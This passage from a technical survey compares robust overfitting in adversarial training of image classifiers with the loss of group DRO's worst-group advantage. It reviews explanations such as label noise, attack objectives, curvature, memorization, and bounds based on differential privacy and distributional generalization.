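Donhauser and colleagues mention minority groups as motivation and cite the worst-group findings of Sagawa and colleagues as related work, but none of their theorems involves groups. They prove that robust risk is an upper bound on the risk after a limited shift in the mean of the inputs, again perpendicular to $\theta^\star$. A model with low robust risk therefore also has low risk under such shifts. This doesn't show that interpolation hurts under them, because the upper bound can rise without the risk itself rising.

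In the regression model, one can calculate what happens when every input moves by the same vector. The largest possible risk is

$$a+b+\epsilon^2 b$$

With two dimensions per example and a shift of 0.4, this is 0.540 for the interpolator and 0.557 for ridge regression with a penalty of 0.3. That penalty helped against an attacker but is harmful here. The best penalty is much smaller, about 0.04, and improves on the interpolator by less than 0.002.

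The formula lacks the robust risk's square-root term, which arises because an attacker can choose a direction for each input separately and so always increase the error. A common shift increases some errors and reduces others. Most of the clean-label harm in this model therefore depends on taking the maximum for each input before averaging, as in adversarial training but not group DRO. A mean shift also moves the inputs, unlike a change in group weights.

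Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a result much closer to the group setting. Their training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals. A core feature has the same relation to the label in both environments, but the strength $s$ of a spurious feature's relation to the label differs between them. Each input also contains noise in many dimensions. The robust error is the highest average error for any $s$ from −1 to 1, so the maximum is outside the average.

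Exact fitting can harm worst-case accuracy even when the labels are clean enough that a classifier using only the core feature would, with high probability, fit all the training data. Learning algorithms can't reliably find that classifier among the many others that fit. Wald and colleagues prove that, in suitable settings, any linear classifier learned by separating the training data with a given margin has a robust error of at least 50%, with 99% probability. In the same settings, a two-stage method that doesn't fit the training data exactly can make the error as small as desired.

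The reason is easiest to see when $s$ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. A classifier built from the training examples avoids the spurious feature only if the examples from the first environment have a total weight of about zero. But in high dimensions the examples are nearly perpendicular, so fitting each one with a margin requires giving it positive weight. These weights add up, so the classifier uses the spurious feature.

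In simulations with 800 examples from the first environment and 100 from the second, group DRO had clearly higher robust accuracy than ERM in low dimensions. The two converged as the dimension grew and both fitted all the data. Wald and colleagues also tested a fairness penalty on Waterbirds, using linear classifiers on random features from a pretrained network. The penalty was meant to equalize false negative rates between backgrounds, but it worked only below about 1,000 features, roughly the point where the classifier began to fit all the training data.

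The harm here is much larger than in the noiseless regression problem, though the theorem covers specially chosen settings. In both cases, exact fitting puts weight on directions unrelated to the true label. An attacker can exploit any of these directions, while a change of environment exposes only the spurious one. Cleaning the labels would not remove the problem in either model.

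## Which causes of robust overfitting are specific to adversarial training?

Most explanations of robust overfitting depend on an attacker that alters the training images, which group DRO lacks. Wrong labels on perturbed images and training data that become harder to learn from are therefore specific to adversarial training. Memorization is the best candidate for a shared cause, although the two methods memorize different kinds of examples. None of the studies behind these explanations tested group DRO, so one can only infer from how it works whether it has similar causes.

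### Perturbed images with the wrong labels

Adversarial training gives a perturbed image the same label as the original, but that label may no longer fit. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that this mismatch acts as label noise. Suppose a perturbation makes a picture of a cat slightly ambiguous, so that "cat" is the correct label with a probability of only 0.9. If adversarial training labels many such pictures "cat", about 10% of those labels are in effect wrong.

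They prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels $p_e$, for an attacker who knows the true label probabilities. Without a term for sampling error, it is

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

$\epsilon$ is the budget, and $q$ is the average probability that an unperturbed image's label is right. $L$ limits how steeply this probability changes as the image changes, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the probability's smallest and largest curvature. At small budgets, the bound grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the unperturbed images. Robust overfitting also increased with both in the paper's experiments.

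Dong and colleagues also tested training without an attacker that responds to the network. They used an already robust network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. The new network clearly overfitted with perturbations of up to 16/255. It did not overfit on the original images, or on images with random noise at a radius of 80/255. Late overfitting therefore doesn't require an attacker that keeps responding to the network, but it seems to require adversarial perturbations.

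Two results of Wang and colleagues are harder to explain by label noise. Robust overfitting shrank at budgets above about 10/255, although the labels should match the examples even less well at those budgets. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 10/255 or 12/255 after the learning-rate cut also reduced robust overfitting. Label noise can explain these results only if the network fails to fit the noisier examples.

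The random-label test in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* is also hard to reconcile with the view that wrong labels cause the late decline, because shuffling the labels of hard images did not worsen it. Shuffling the labels of equally many learnable images did severe damage. One possible reply is that the hard images' original labels were already no better than random once the attacker had perturbed the images.

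Group DRO cannot create such a mismatch because it doesn't change the images, but it can amplify ordinary labelling errors. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 landbirds on land and 1% of them are labelled "waterbird". These 30 images would join the 56 real waterbirds on land and make up about a third of that group. Group DRO would raise their weight along with that of the real waterbirds. This could worsen the collapse, but Wald and colleagues' theorem shows that exact fitting can ruin worst-case accuracy even without wrong labels.

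### Training data that become harder to learn from

The attack depends on the network, so the training data change as the network trains. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, tested whether the data become harder to generalize from. At each of several checkpoints, they attacked all the training and test images and saved the results. They then trained a new network from scratch on the saved training images, without further attacks.

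On CIFAR-10, the new network's error on the frozen test images rose from 3.6% for the 80th checkpoint to 23.9% for the 120th. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 49%. The rise coincided with the start of robust overfitting, and stronger weight decay reduced both the rise and the overfitting. On MNIST, where there was no robust overfitting, the error stayed low.

Tian and Mao attribute the difficulty to what they call local dispersion. Let $Q(x)$ be the attacked version of image $x$, and let $\rho$ and $\rho'$ be two random perturbations within the budget. The local dispersion is

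$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Q(x+\rho) - Q(x+\rho') \rVert_2^2$$

Dispersion is small when the attack moves nearly identical images in nearly the same way, which makes an attacked test image likely to resemble an attacked training image. An upper bound on the generalization gap grows with the square root of the average dispersion. As training continued, dispersion increased even though the attacked images moved closer to the originals. The suspected cause is that the decision boundary bends more sharply as the network memorizes perturbed images, so the attack moves neighbouring images in different directions.

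If that is right, the harder data are a result of memorization as well as a possible cause of further overfitting. Another weakness of the experiment is that the attack uses the true label of every image, including the test images, so a consistent attack may leave a pattern that reveals the label. This could explain why the new network did as well on images from the 80th checkpoint as networks usually do on unperturbed ones. Some of the later rise in error may come from the loss of that pattern.

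Freezing group DRO's data at a checkpoint would give the original images with a set of weights. The weighted images could also be harder to generalize from, since putting all the weight on 56 images leaves only those 56 to learn from. But if Byrd and Lipton's results carry over, a new network trained on the original images with any positive weights should end up close to one trained with ERM.

### An attacker with the wrong objective

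PGD looks for perturbations that maximize the loss, but an attacker should look for ones that make the network misclassify. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) attributes robust overfitting to this difference.

Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. One makes the network give every class a probability of about 0.1, with the right class very slightly ahead, so the loss is about 2.3 but the classification is still correct. The other makes it give the right class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so the loss is only about 0.7 but the classification is wrong. An attacker who maximizes the loss chooses the first perturbation and misses the one that causes an error.

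Their alternative attack, BETA, searches for the perturbation that most raises each wrong class's score relative to the right class, then keeps the most successful one. Training still minimizes the usual loss on the perturbed examples, so the attack and the training no longer have the same objective. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

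| Attack in testing | PGD training, best | PGD training, last | BETA training, best | BETA training, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.7 | 39.9 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 45.9 | 39.5 | 45.2 | 45.0 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 43.6 | 40.2 | 44.5 | 44.4 |
| APGD | 44.4 | 42.6 | 44.3 | 44.1 |

BETA training nearly eliminates the fall in robust accuracy under every attack. The PGD-trained network's loss of only 1.7 points under APGD is suspect, and it makes the difference between BETA and PGD training look much smaller under that attack. APGD is normally stronger than ordinary PGD, yet the last PGD-trained checkpoint does better against APGD than against ten steps of PGD. That checkpoint's true robust accuracy can't be above 39.5%, because the 40-step attack already reduces it to that level.

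The experiment does not show that the objective was the reason, because BETA is also a more thorough attack that runs a separate search for each of nine wrong classes. Wang and colleagues reduced robust overfitting by strengthening the attack without changing its objective. A fairer comparison would also give PGD nine searches per image. The usual loss is not enough to cause robust overfitting by itself, since Wang and colleagues used it and saw no late decline when they kept the learning rate high.

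Group DRO has a similar mismatch because it focuses on the group with the highest loss, which may not be the one with the lowest accuracy. Suppose the network misclassifies 10% of the examples in one group, with a loss of 10 on each, and has no loss on the rest, so the group's average loss is 1. In another group, it misclassifies 40% of the examples, with a loss of 1 on each, and has a loss of 0.2 on each of the others, for an average of 0.52. Group DRO would concentrate on the first group, where accuracy is 90%, and neglect the second, where it is 60%.

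But this mismatch disappears as the network fits its data, because an example with a loss close to zero cannot be misclassified. It therefore can't explain why group DRO loses its advantage after that point. Robey and colleagues' explanation is limited in the same way. When an image's highest loss under any permitted perturbation is close to zero, none of those perturbations causes an error, so a better objective can help only on images the network has not yet fitted under attack.

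### What the network memorizes after the learning-rate cut

Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a trainer. At a high learning rate, the two are balanced, and the network cannot fit everything the attacker adds. Cutting the learning rate lets the network draw more intricate boundaries around individual images, and it starts to memorize non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can change.

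Suppose the attacker adds a dog-like pattern to a training image of a cat. Before the cut, the network classifies the result as a dog. After the cut, it learns to classify it as a cat, and so learns to treat the dog-like pattern as evidence for "cat". Adding a pattern that really belongs to dogs to a test image of a dog may then be enough to make the network classify it as a cat, and such a pattern is easy to find when starting from a picture of a dog.

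The first step was tested on attacked training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60. After epoch 150, the network still misclassified more than three quarters of these images if the learning rate had not been cut. With a cut, it classified most of them correctly, but this improvement did not carry over to test images.

The second step of the theory also predicts that if training attacks often made the network mistake cats for dogs before the learning-rate cut, the network should more often mistake test images of dogs for cats afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation between opposite errors. It grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one. The result supports their mechanism over a general loss of robustness, but it does not rule out label noise, because training on a dog-like image wrongly labelled "cat" would teach the network the same false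 association.

The two explanations differ on how much the learning rate matters. Dong and colleagues observed robust overfitting at a fixed rate, whereas Wang and colleagues found none unless the rate was cut. The results may be compatible if Dong and colleagues' rate was low from the start, or if overfitting at a high rate takes more than 200 epochs to appear, since Dong and colleagues trained for far longer. After about 1,000 epochs, the robust test error of their largest network started to fall again. Medium-sized networks did not recover, and the error of small ones never rose.

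Like adversarial training, group DRO is a two-player game, and a lower learning rate could help a network memorize rare examples. But a cut in the learning rate is not necessary for worst-group accuracy to fall, since it fell on CelebA with a constant learning rate. That rate may already have been low enough for memorization, as Rice and colleagues suspect for robust overfitting on SVHN. Training group DRO at a high learning rate and cutting it at different epochs could test this.

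The harm would still take a different form. A network that memorizes a waterbird photo by an unusual tree in it might learn to associate the tree with waterbirds, but this hurts accuracy only on test images that contain something similar. When an adversarially trained network is tested, an attacker searches for such false associations on every image.

### Curvature and noise

A cut in the learning rate also changes which parameters training can reach. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, derive an upper bound on robust test loss that changes during training. One term in it depends on curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends as the parameters move in a given direction. Write $\lambda$ for the curvature in one direction, $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the parameters in that direction, $\gamma$ for the noise in the gradients, $\eta$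 for the learning rate and $\kappa$ for momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Once training has settled at a given rate, the term is proportional to

$$\lambda\sigma^2 \;=\; \frac{\eta\,\gamma}{(1-\kappa)\left(2-\dfrac{\eta\lambda}{1+\kappa}\right)}$$

Training is stable only if the curvature $\lambda$ stays below $2(1+\kappa)/\eta$, where $\kappa$ is the momentum and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With the momentum of 0.9 used in training, this limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 380 at 0.01, so the first learning-rate cut lets the network move into regions with up to ten times the curvature.

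The formula may explain why robust accuracy first jumps and then declines. A tenfold cut in $\eta$ immediately shrinks the term. Between epochs 100 and 150 on CIFAR-10, the largest curvatures grew about fourfold and the gradient noise twofold, so the term grew again. In ordinary training, both quantities fell to nearly zero after the second cut.

The match is better in direction than in size. Unless curvature is close to its limit, it nearly cancels out of the formula, and most of the later growth comes from the noise. Doubling the noise would undo only a small part of a tenfold reduction. The bound also may not follow the actual robust loss closely.

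It is also unclear whether curvature causes robust overfitting. Xu and Zhang argue that a network can't reach a very low adversarial loss without high curvature in some directions, which would make curvature a by-product of fitting perturbed images. Adversarial weight perturbation, a method that penalizes sharp curvature, kept curvature and noise low and improved robust generalization. But it also left the training loss high, so it may have worked by preventing the network from fitting its data.

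Group DRO could have noisy gradients early in training, when a few images carry much of the weight. But as the model fits the unperturbed training images, their gradients shrink, so curvature and gradient noise should fall late in training, as they do with ERM. No study seems to have measured this. If curvature and noise instead kept growing while worst-group accuracy fell, that would be good evidence that robust overfitting and the collapse of group DRO share a mechanism.

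### Losing features that classes share

Wei and colleagues propose that the network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the image shows a car. Once the robust training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying only on features specific to one class. It then has less other evidence to use when an attacker disturbs those features.

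They measure how much the classes share features in the network's final layer. For each class, they multiply each feature's activity on attacked test images by its weight in that class's score. They then calculate the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors for each pair of classes and add up the positive values. The table gives this total (the similarity score), followed by robust accuracy in per cent, for three training budgets on CIFAR-10.

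| Budget | Similarity, epoch 10 | Similarity, best | Similarity, last | Accuracy, epoch 10 | Accuracy, best | Accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

The similarity score falls with robust accuracy at every budget, and both drops get smaller as the budget increases. This would explain why robust overfitting weakens at very large budgets, where the network never learns many shared features. But the score does not determine robustness, because at every budget the last checkpoint is more robust than the network was at epoch 10, even though it uses shared features less.

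Wei and colleagues also analyse a linear model with three classes, in which each class has its own feature and each pair of classes shares another. Above a certain perturbation budget, minimizing the robust loss sets the weight on shared features to zero, although a positive weight would increase robust accuracy. The loss averages over the whole data distribution, so this result involves no overfitting to a training set. It shows a mismatch between loss and accuracy, related to the one that Robey and colleagues describe, but here the mismatch affects the network's weights instead of the attacker's perturbations.

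Both explanations could account for why training on softer labels reduces robust overfitting. When Dong and colleagues replaced the usual labels with calibrated predictions from a robust network, the late fall in robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank from 5.93 points to 0.25. They attribute this to less label noise. Wei and colleagues found that a similar method preserved the shared features, and they attribute the benefit to those features. One could separate the two explanations by correcting the labels while penalizing the use of shared features.

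In the group setting, the closest equivalent is a feature shared by groups with the same label, such as the shape of a waterbird on either background. A network that memorizes 56 waterbirds on land may rely less on shape, but Izmailov and colleagues found that most of the useful features remained and that a new final layer could recover them. The same may be true in adversarial training. The similarity score includes the weights of the final layer, so it could fall even if the features themselves had not changed.

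### Easy images, hard images and memorization

If memorization is the cause, it should matter which images the network memorizes. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tried to identify those images by changing the training data at epoch 100, just before robust overfitting begins. Removing the CIFAR-10 images whose loss under attack was below 1.5 made robust overfitting much weaker, but it remained severe when they kept those images and removed only the perturbations. They conclude that the original images cause the problem, not the perturbations.

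That conclusion is too strong. The images with higher losses were still perturbed. Training on unperturbed versions of the other images could also reduce robustness simply because the network is no longer trained to resist attacks on them, so the decline in robust accuracy may not be robust overfitting.

Yu and colleagues' explanation is more plausible than the ablation alone suggests. They propose that some features withstand attacks on the training images but not on test images, and that the network learns more of these features as the gap between its training and test performance grows. They use this to explain why two opposite remedies work. One gives low-loss images less weight, so the network learns fewer of these unreliable features. The other raises the loss on the same images, which prevents the network from fitting them too closely.

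These results seem to conflict with *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, which attributes robust overfitting to images that are hard for the network. Tian and Mao mention the same disagreement between earlier studies, some of which attribute it to high-loss examples and others to low-loss ones. Timing may explain the disagreement, because a hard image has a high loss at first but a low loss once the network has memorized it. A rule that keeps removing low-loss images would therefore also remove hard images just as the network finishes memorizing them. Comparing the images removed at each epoch with those that were hard at the peak would show whether this happens.

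*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) proves that a relatively small network can classify normal images well and resist attacks on its training images by memorizing the training data. Resisting attacks on new images may require a far larger network in the worst case. For a two-layer network on structured data, the paper also proves that adversarial training learns part of the true feature and memorizes random noise in the training examples. This explains a large robust generalization gap more directly than a decline in robust test accuracy late in training.

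Of all these theories, this one has the closest counterpart in group-robust training. The linear classifier studied by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues also combines a rule that works on most examples with memorization of the rest. According to both theories, training produces this combination because a solution that generalizes in the worst case requires a larger network in adversarial training, or a parameter vector with a larger norm in group-robust training.

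But the memorized examples have different roles. In adversarial training, the random-label test suggests that the hard images are not needed. The 56 waterbirds on land are also hard to fit, but they are among the few images from which the network can learn that the background is sometimes misleading. Shuffling their labels would probably remove group DRO's early advantage and whatever is left of it at the end of training.

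## Can one measure of generalization cover both failures?

One measure can cover both failures, because in each a network's worst-case behaviour on its training data does not carry over to new data. Kulynych and colleagues build a theory on this common feature and derive a remedy from it, adding random noise to the gradients, which they tried in both settings. But the measure only describes the gap between training and test behaviour, not how it arises, and the remedy probably works by keeping the network from fitting its training data.

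### Closeness on every property

Ordinary generalization compares the average loss on training data with the average loss on new data. Distributional generalization compares every property that takes values between 0 and 1. Let $S$ be a random training set, $\theta_S$ the parameters that an algorithm learns from it, and $\varphi(z;\theta)$ any such property of an example $z$ and a model. The algorithm satisfies distributional generalization at level $\tau$ if

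$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{z \text{ from } S}\,[\varphi(z;\theta_S)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \text{ new}}\,[\varphi(z;\theta_S)]\,\Big| \;\le\; \tau \quad\text{for every } \varphi$$

Both expectations also average over training sets and over any randomness in training.

Group loss and adversarial loss are both such properties if the loss $\ell$ is between 0 and 1, as it is when it counts errors. For a group $g$, $\varphi(z;\theta)$ is the loss if the example belongs to $g$ and 0 otherwise. For an attack, $\varphi(z;\theta)$ is $\ell(A_\theta(z);\theta)$, where $A_\theta(z)$ is the perturbed example that the attack produces. The attack can depend on the model because $\varphi$ is allowed to depend on $\theta$.

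This requirement is very strict. Suppose a network has a loss below 0.01 on every training image but on only 60% of new ones. Having a loss below 0.01 is a property with values 0 and 1, so $\tau$ is at least 0.4, even if the network classifies 95% of new images correctly. Kulynych and colleagues note that $\tau$ is equivalent to how well an outsider could use the model to tell training examples from new ones. A network that memorizes its data therefore fails the requirement even if the memorization does no harm.

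### From privacy to a bound on the gap

One way to guarantee a small $\tau$ is differential privacy, which is meant to prevent anyone from learning whether a dataset included a particular person. Take any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example, and any set $K$ of possible models. An algorithm is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$P(\theta_S \in K) \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\, P(\theta_{S'} \in K) + \delta$$

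Here $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are privacy parameters, not attack budgets or perturbations. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, replacing one example can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely.

Privacy implies stability. An algorithm is $\tau$-stable in total variation if replacing one training example changes the probability that it outputs a model in any given set by at most $\tau$. Kulynych and colleagues prove that every $\tau$-stable algorithm satisfies distributional generalization at level $\tau$.

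The proof replaces one training example. If we train a model on a dataset that contains $z$, the average of $\varphi$ on $z$ is the training value. If we replace $z$ with a fresh example before training, the average of $\varphi$ on $z$ is the test value, because the model was not trained on $z$. The two datasets differ in one example, so the averages differ by at most $\tau$, whatever the size of the network.

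To find how much stability privacy provides, imagine someone trying to tell from the model which of the two datasets produced it. Let $a$ be the chance of wrongly answering $S'$ and $b$ the chance of wrongly answering $S$. Privacy requires both $a + e^{\epsilon} b \ge 1-\delta$ and $e^{\epsilon} a + b \ge 1-\delta$. Adding these gives a lower limit on $a+b$, and the total variation distance is 1 minus the smallest possible $a+b$. The algorithm is therefore stable with

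$$\tau \;=\; \frac{e^{\epsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\epsilon} + 1}$$

With $\delta = 0$, this bound is about 0.46 at $\epsilon = 1$ and 0.05 at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The simpler bound $e^{\epsilon} - 1 + \delta$ gives 1.72 and 0.105. The 1.72 is vacuous, because two averages between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

The new bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose a dataset is a single bit, and an algorithm reports it correctly 73% of the time and wrongly 27% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.7, so the algorithm is private at $\epsilon = 1$. Changing the bit changes the chance of reporting a 1 by exactly 46 percentage points.

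More data does not shrink the bound if $\epsilon$ stays fixed. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) makes the related point that privacy implies generalization only if $\epsilon$ decreases as the dataset grows.

### Privacy limits how closely a model can fit

Describing the gap with a single number leaves out an important consequence of privacy. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) replaces the number with a curve that depends on the training error, and recovers the earlier result from that curve. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, derive the same curve within a more general theory. They argue that bounds of the older form are loose or vacuous for rare events and under-represented groups.

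With $\delta = 0$, the curve takes a simple form. Writing $e_{\text{train}}$ and $e_{\text{test}}$ for the average error on training and new data,

$$e_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \min\!\big(e^{\epsilon}\, e_{\text{train}},\;\; 1 - e^{-\epsilon}(1 - e_{\text{train}})\big)$$

At $\epsilon = 1$, a training error of 1% guarantees a test error of at most 2.7%, whereas the single-number bound is 47%. The two bounds are equal only at a training error of 27%, where both are 73%.

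With private training, a training error of zero would guarantee a test error of zero, so a complete fit is impossible unless the model is also perfect on new data. In Rice and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 run, the lowest robust test error was 43.2%. A private algorithm with $\epsilon = 1$ and the same average robust test error would have an average robust training error of at least 16%. A positive $\delta$ lowers this minimum slightly.

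### Small groups and single training runs

Distributional generalization gives only a weak guarantee for small groups when it is applied directly to group loss. This loss is zero for every example outside the group, so if its average over all examples can differ by $\tau$ between training and test, the average within the group can differ by $\tau$ divided by the group's share of the data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. With $\tau = 0.05$, the bound on their error gap is more than 4, which is uninformative because an error gap cannot exceed 1.

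Stability gives a better guarantee. Swapping a waterbird on land for a fresh waterbird on land still changes only one example in the dataset, so the same $\tau$ limits the gap within the group. This holds for any group with at least one training example.

But stability is harder to achieve when groups are small. Kulynych and colleagues combine private training with importance sampling, which draws examples from rare groups more often. To sample the four CelebA groups equally, this method has to draw each image of a blond man about 29 times as often as uniform sampling would. The model then depends more on each of these images, which weakens the privacy guarantee. Private training can also prevent the error on small groups from falling below some minimum. Kulynych and colleagues report that this limit vanishes for groups of more than 100 examples, but the Waterbirds training set has only 56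 images of waterbirds on land.

Other theoretical work also finds that group measures transfer poorly when groups are small. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Laakom, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the difference between two groups' average predictions. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, this difference was larger on test data than on training data, both with ERM and with three methods designed to reduce it. With some of those methods, the gap between the training and test values was twice as large as with ERM. One can read this as a failure related to group-robust collapse, in which training for a group measure makes that measure less reliable.

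Laakom and colleagues prove a bound that grows with the information the model contains about its training data, and with

$$\frac{1}{n_0+2} + \frac{1}{n_1+2}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the group sizes. With 100 examples, this term is about four times as large for groups of 95 and 5 as for two groups of 50. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) proves a similar result, which requires that the model adapt only a little to the data and that neither group's share vanish. Both results rely on average measures of dependence on the data. Stability limits the influence of every single example, which is why it can also protect the members of a small group.

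Worst-group error needs more care than robust error because it is a maximum over several averages, while robust error is an average of a single property. A bound on each group's average gap does not directly bound the gap in that maximum.

The theory also concerns averages over many training runs. Kulynych and colleagues describe an artificial algorithm whose classifiers always have a test error of about 50%. Half of them have a training error of 0% and the other half 100%, so the average gap between training and test error is zero, even though the gap for each classifier is about 50 percentage points. Stability rules this out when the dataset is large enough. For example, with $\tau = 0.05$ and at least 800 examples, the average absolute gap is at most 20 percentage points.

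### Private training restores the effect of the weights

In the clearest group experiment, Kulynych and colleagues trained networks on CelebA for 50 epochs, without early stopping or other regularization. For private training they used DP-SGD, a version of SGD that limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise. The table gives the percentage accuracy on blond men.

| Training method | Training data | Test data |
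|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99 | 42 |
| Importance weighting | 99 | 49 |
| Importance sampling | 100 | 38 |
| Private training | 41 | 29 |
| Private training with importance sampling | 96 | 85 |

Private training alone reduced the gap from 57 points to 12, but it also reduced test accuracy, because the network now misclassified most blond men even in the training data. Importance sampling did not help an ordinary network, but it raised the private network's test accuracy by 56 points. A small gap is useful only if the network also achieves the desired result on the training data.

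This fits the earlier evidence that weights lose their effect when a network fits all its data. The network trained privately with importance sampling still misclassified 10% to 12% of the people without blond hair in its training data. In testing, its accuracy on people without blond hair was 91% for women and 92% for men, compared with 97% and 100% for ordinary training. The experiment used fixed sampling rates instead of group DRO, but both methods protect rare groups in the same way.

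Kulynych and colleagues measure the gap by comparing worst-group accuracy in training and testing, because they say the worst group was always the same in both. In this table, though, the worst group under private training with importance sampling was women without blond hair in training, at 88% accuracy, and blond men in testing. The worst-group gap is therefore only 3 points, although accuracy on blond men fell by 11 points from training to testing.

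The theoretical guarantee was much weaker than these results. In a comparison on CelebA with $\epsilon$ between 2 and 12, importance sampling reduced the largest difference in accuracy between groups by 40 to 60 points and lowered average accuracy by about 8 points. At $\epsilon = 2$, the formula for $\tau$ allows a gap of 76 points. More detailed privacy accounting can give a tighter bound for the same run.

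### Gradient noise without the guarantee

Private training often lowers accuracy, so Kulynych and colleagues also tried a simpler method that keeps the noise but does not limit the size of each gradient. Without that limit, a single unusual example can have a very large effect on the model, so the method has no privacy guarantee and the theorem no longer applies.

They tested it on CelebA, CivilComments, MultiNLI, UTKFace (photographs of faces, grouped by gender and race) and iNaturalist (photographs of organisms, grouped by biological category). The table gives worst-group test accuracy, in per cent, for noise and for weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

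| Dataset | Group DRO, decay | Group DRO, noise | Sampling, decay | Sampling, noise | Weighting, decay | Weighting, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 84.5 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 84.9 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| UTKFace | 85.2 | 87.5 | 85.8 | 85.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| iNaturalist | 67.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| CivilComments | 67.3 | 71.3 | 64.3 | 71.9 | 65.7 | 69.9 |
| MultiNLI | 75.9 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 68.1 | 69.7 |

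Noise did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, but group DRO scored almost 11 points lower with it on iNaturalist. Many of the differences are too small to interpret. Kulynych and colleagues saw validation and test accuracy differ by up to five points, and CelebA has only 182 validation images of blond men. They used early stopping for every method in the table, so the results show that noise is about as useful as weight decay when training stops at the best checkpoint, but not whether it prevents worst-group accuracy from falling later.

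The adversarial training experiment used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Without noise, robust accuracy was about 30 points higher on training images than on test images. Every noise level tested reduced this gap to less than 10 points. A small amount of noise also raised robust test accuracy to about the level early stopping reached, while larger amounts lowered it.

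The noisy network was probably far from fitting all its training data. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped ResNet had a robust test error of 46.9%. If the noisy network had about the same test error and a gap of less than 10 points between training and test error, it must have misclassified more than a third of the training images under attack.

Noise helps with both failures, but this is weak evidence of a shared cause because the theory behind it also covers many other things. Kulynych and colleagues also use a stronger version of distributional generalization to bound differences in calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Few people would infer that poor calibration on new data and robust overfitting must have the same mechanism. Even a useless classifier that always gives the same answer satisfies distributional generalization perfectly.

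The experiments support the weaker conclusion that both failures depend on how closely the network fits its training data. A stronger test would compare several noise levels in both settings without early stopping, but no later study seems to have done this.

### Robust optimization with sampling error

A different theory attributes part of the problem to the objective. Adversarial training prepares the network for perturbed versions of its training images, but not for the fact that those images are only a sample. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, split the average gap between adversarial test loss and adversarial training loss into two parts:

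$$G_{\text{adversarial}} \;=\; G_{\text{ordinary}}(\text{attacked data}) \;+\; G_{\text{shift}}, \qquad G_{\text{shift}} \ge 0$$

The first part is the gap that ordinary training would have on a fixed set of attacked images. The second part is a shift in loss that depends on which network the images are attacked against. Suppose networks A and B train on separate samples, and the images in B's sample are attacked once against each network. If network A has a loss of 1.5 on the images attacked against it and 1.0 on those attacked against network B, the shift is 0.5. The shift is large when a network has adapted too closely to the perturbations used in its training.

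This is consistent with Dong and colleagues' finding that a network can overfit a fixed set of perturbed images. Their experiment covers only the first part, because the attacker did not adapt to the new network.

The theorem is weaker evidence about practical networks. It assumes that the network and the attacker reach a saddle point, where neither can do better by changing alone, and that each training problem has a single solution. Bennouna and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption may fail for neural networks, and the second fails for networks that can fit their data in many ways. The theorem also uses ordinary training on attacked images, not the original ones, as its comparison. It describes the gap at the solution, so it does not explain why robust accuracy would peak and then fall.

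A similar decomposition might work for group DRO, with an adversary that chooses group weights instead of perturbations, but the proof does not apply directly. The proof requires the average adversarial loss over a fresh sample to be an unbiased estimate of the true adversarial loss. The highest group loss in a sample is a biased estimate, because chance variation tends to push the maximum up. Also, once a network fits every example, there is no longer a single worst-case choice of group weights.

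Bennouna and colleagues account for sampling error in the objective. Their "holistic robust" loss lets an adversary perturb each image and then change the data distribution, within a limit $r$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The adversary can give more weight to difficult images and can put some weight on a possible input outside the training set. With no allowance for mislabelled data, that weight can reach $1 - e^{-r}$, or about 9.5% for $r = 0.1$.

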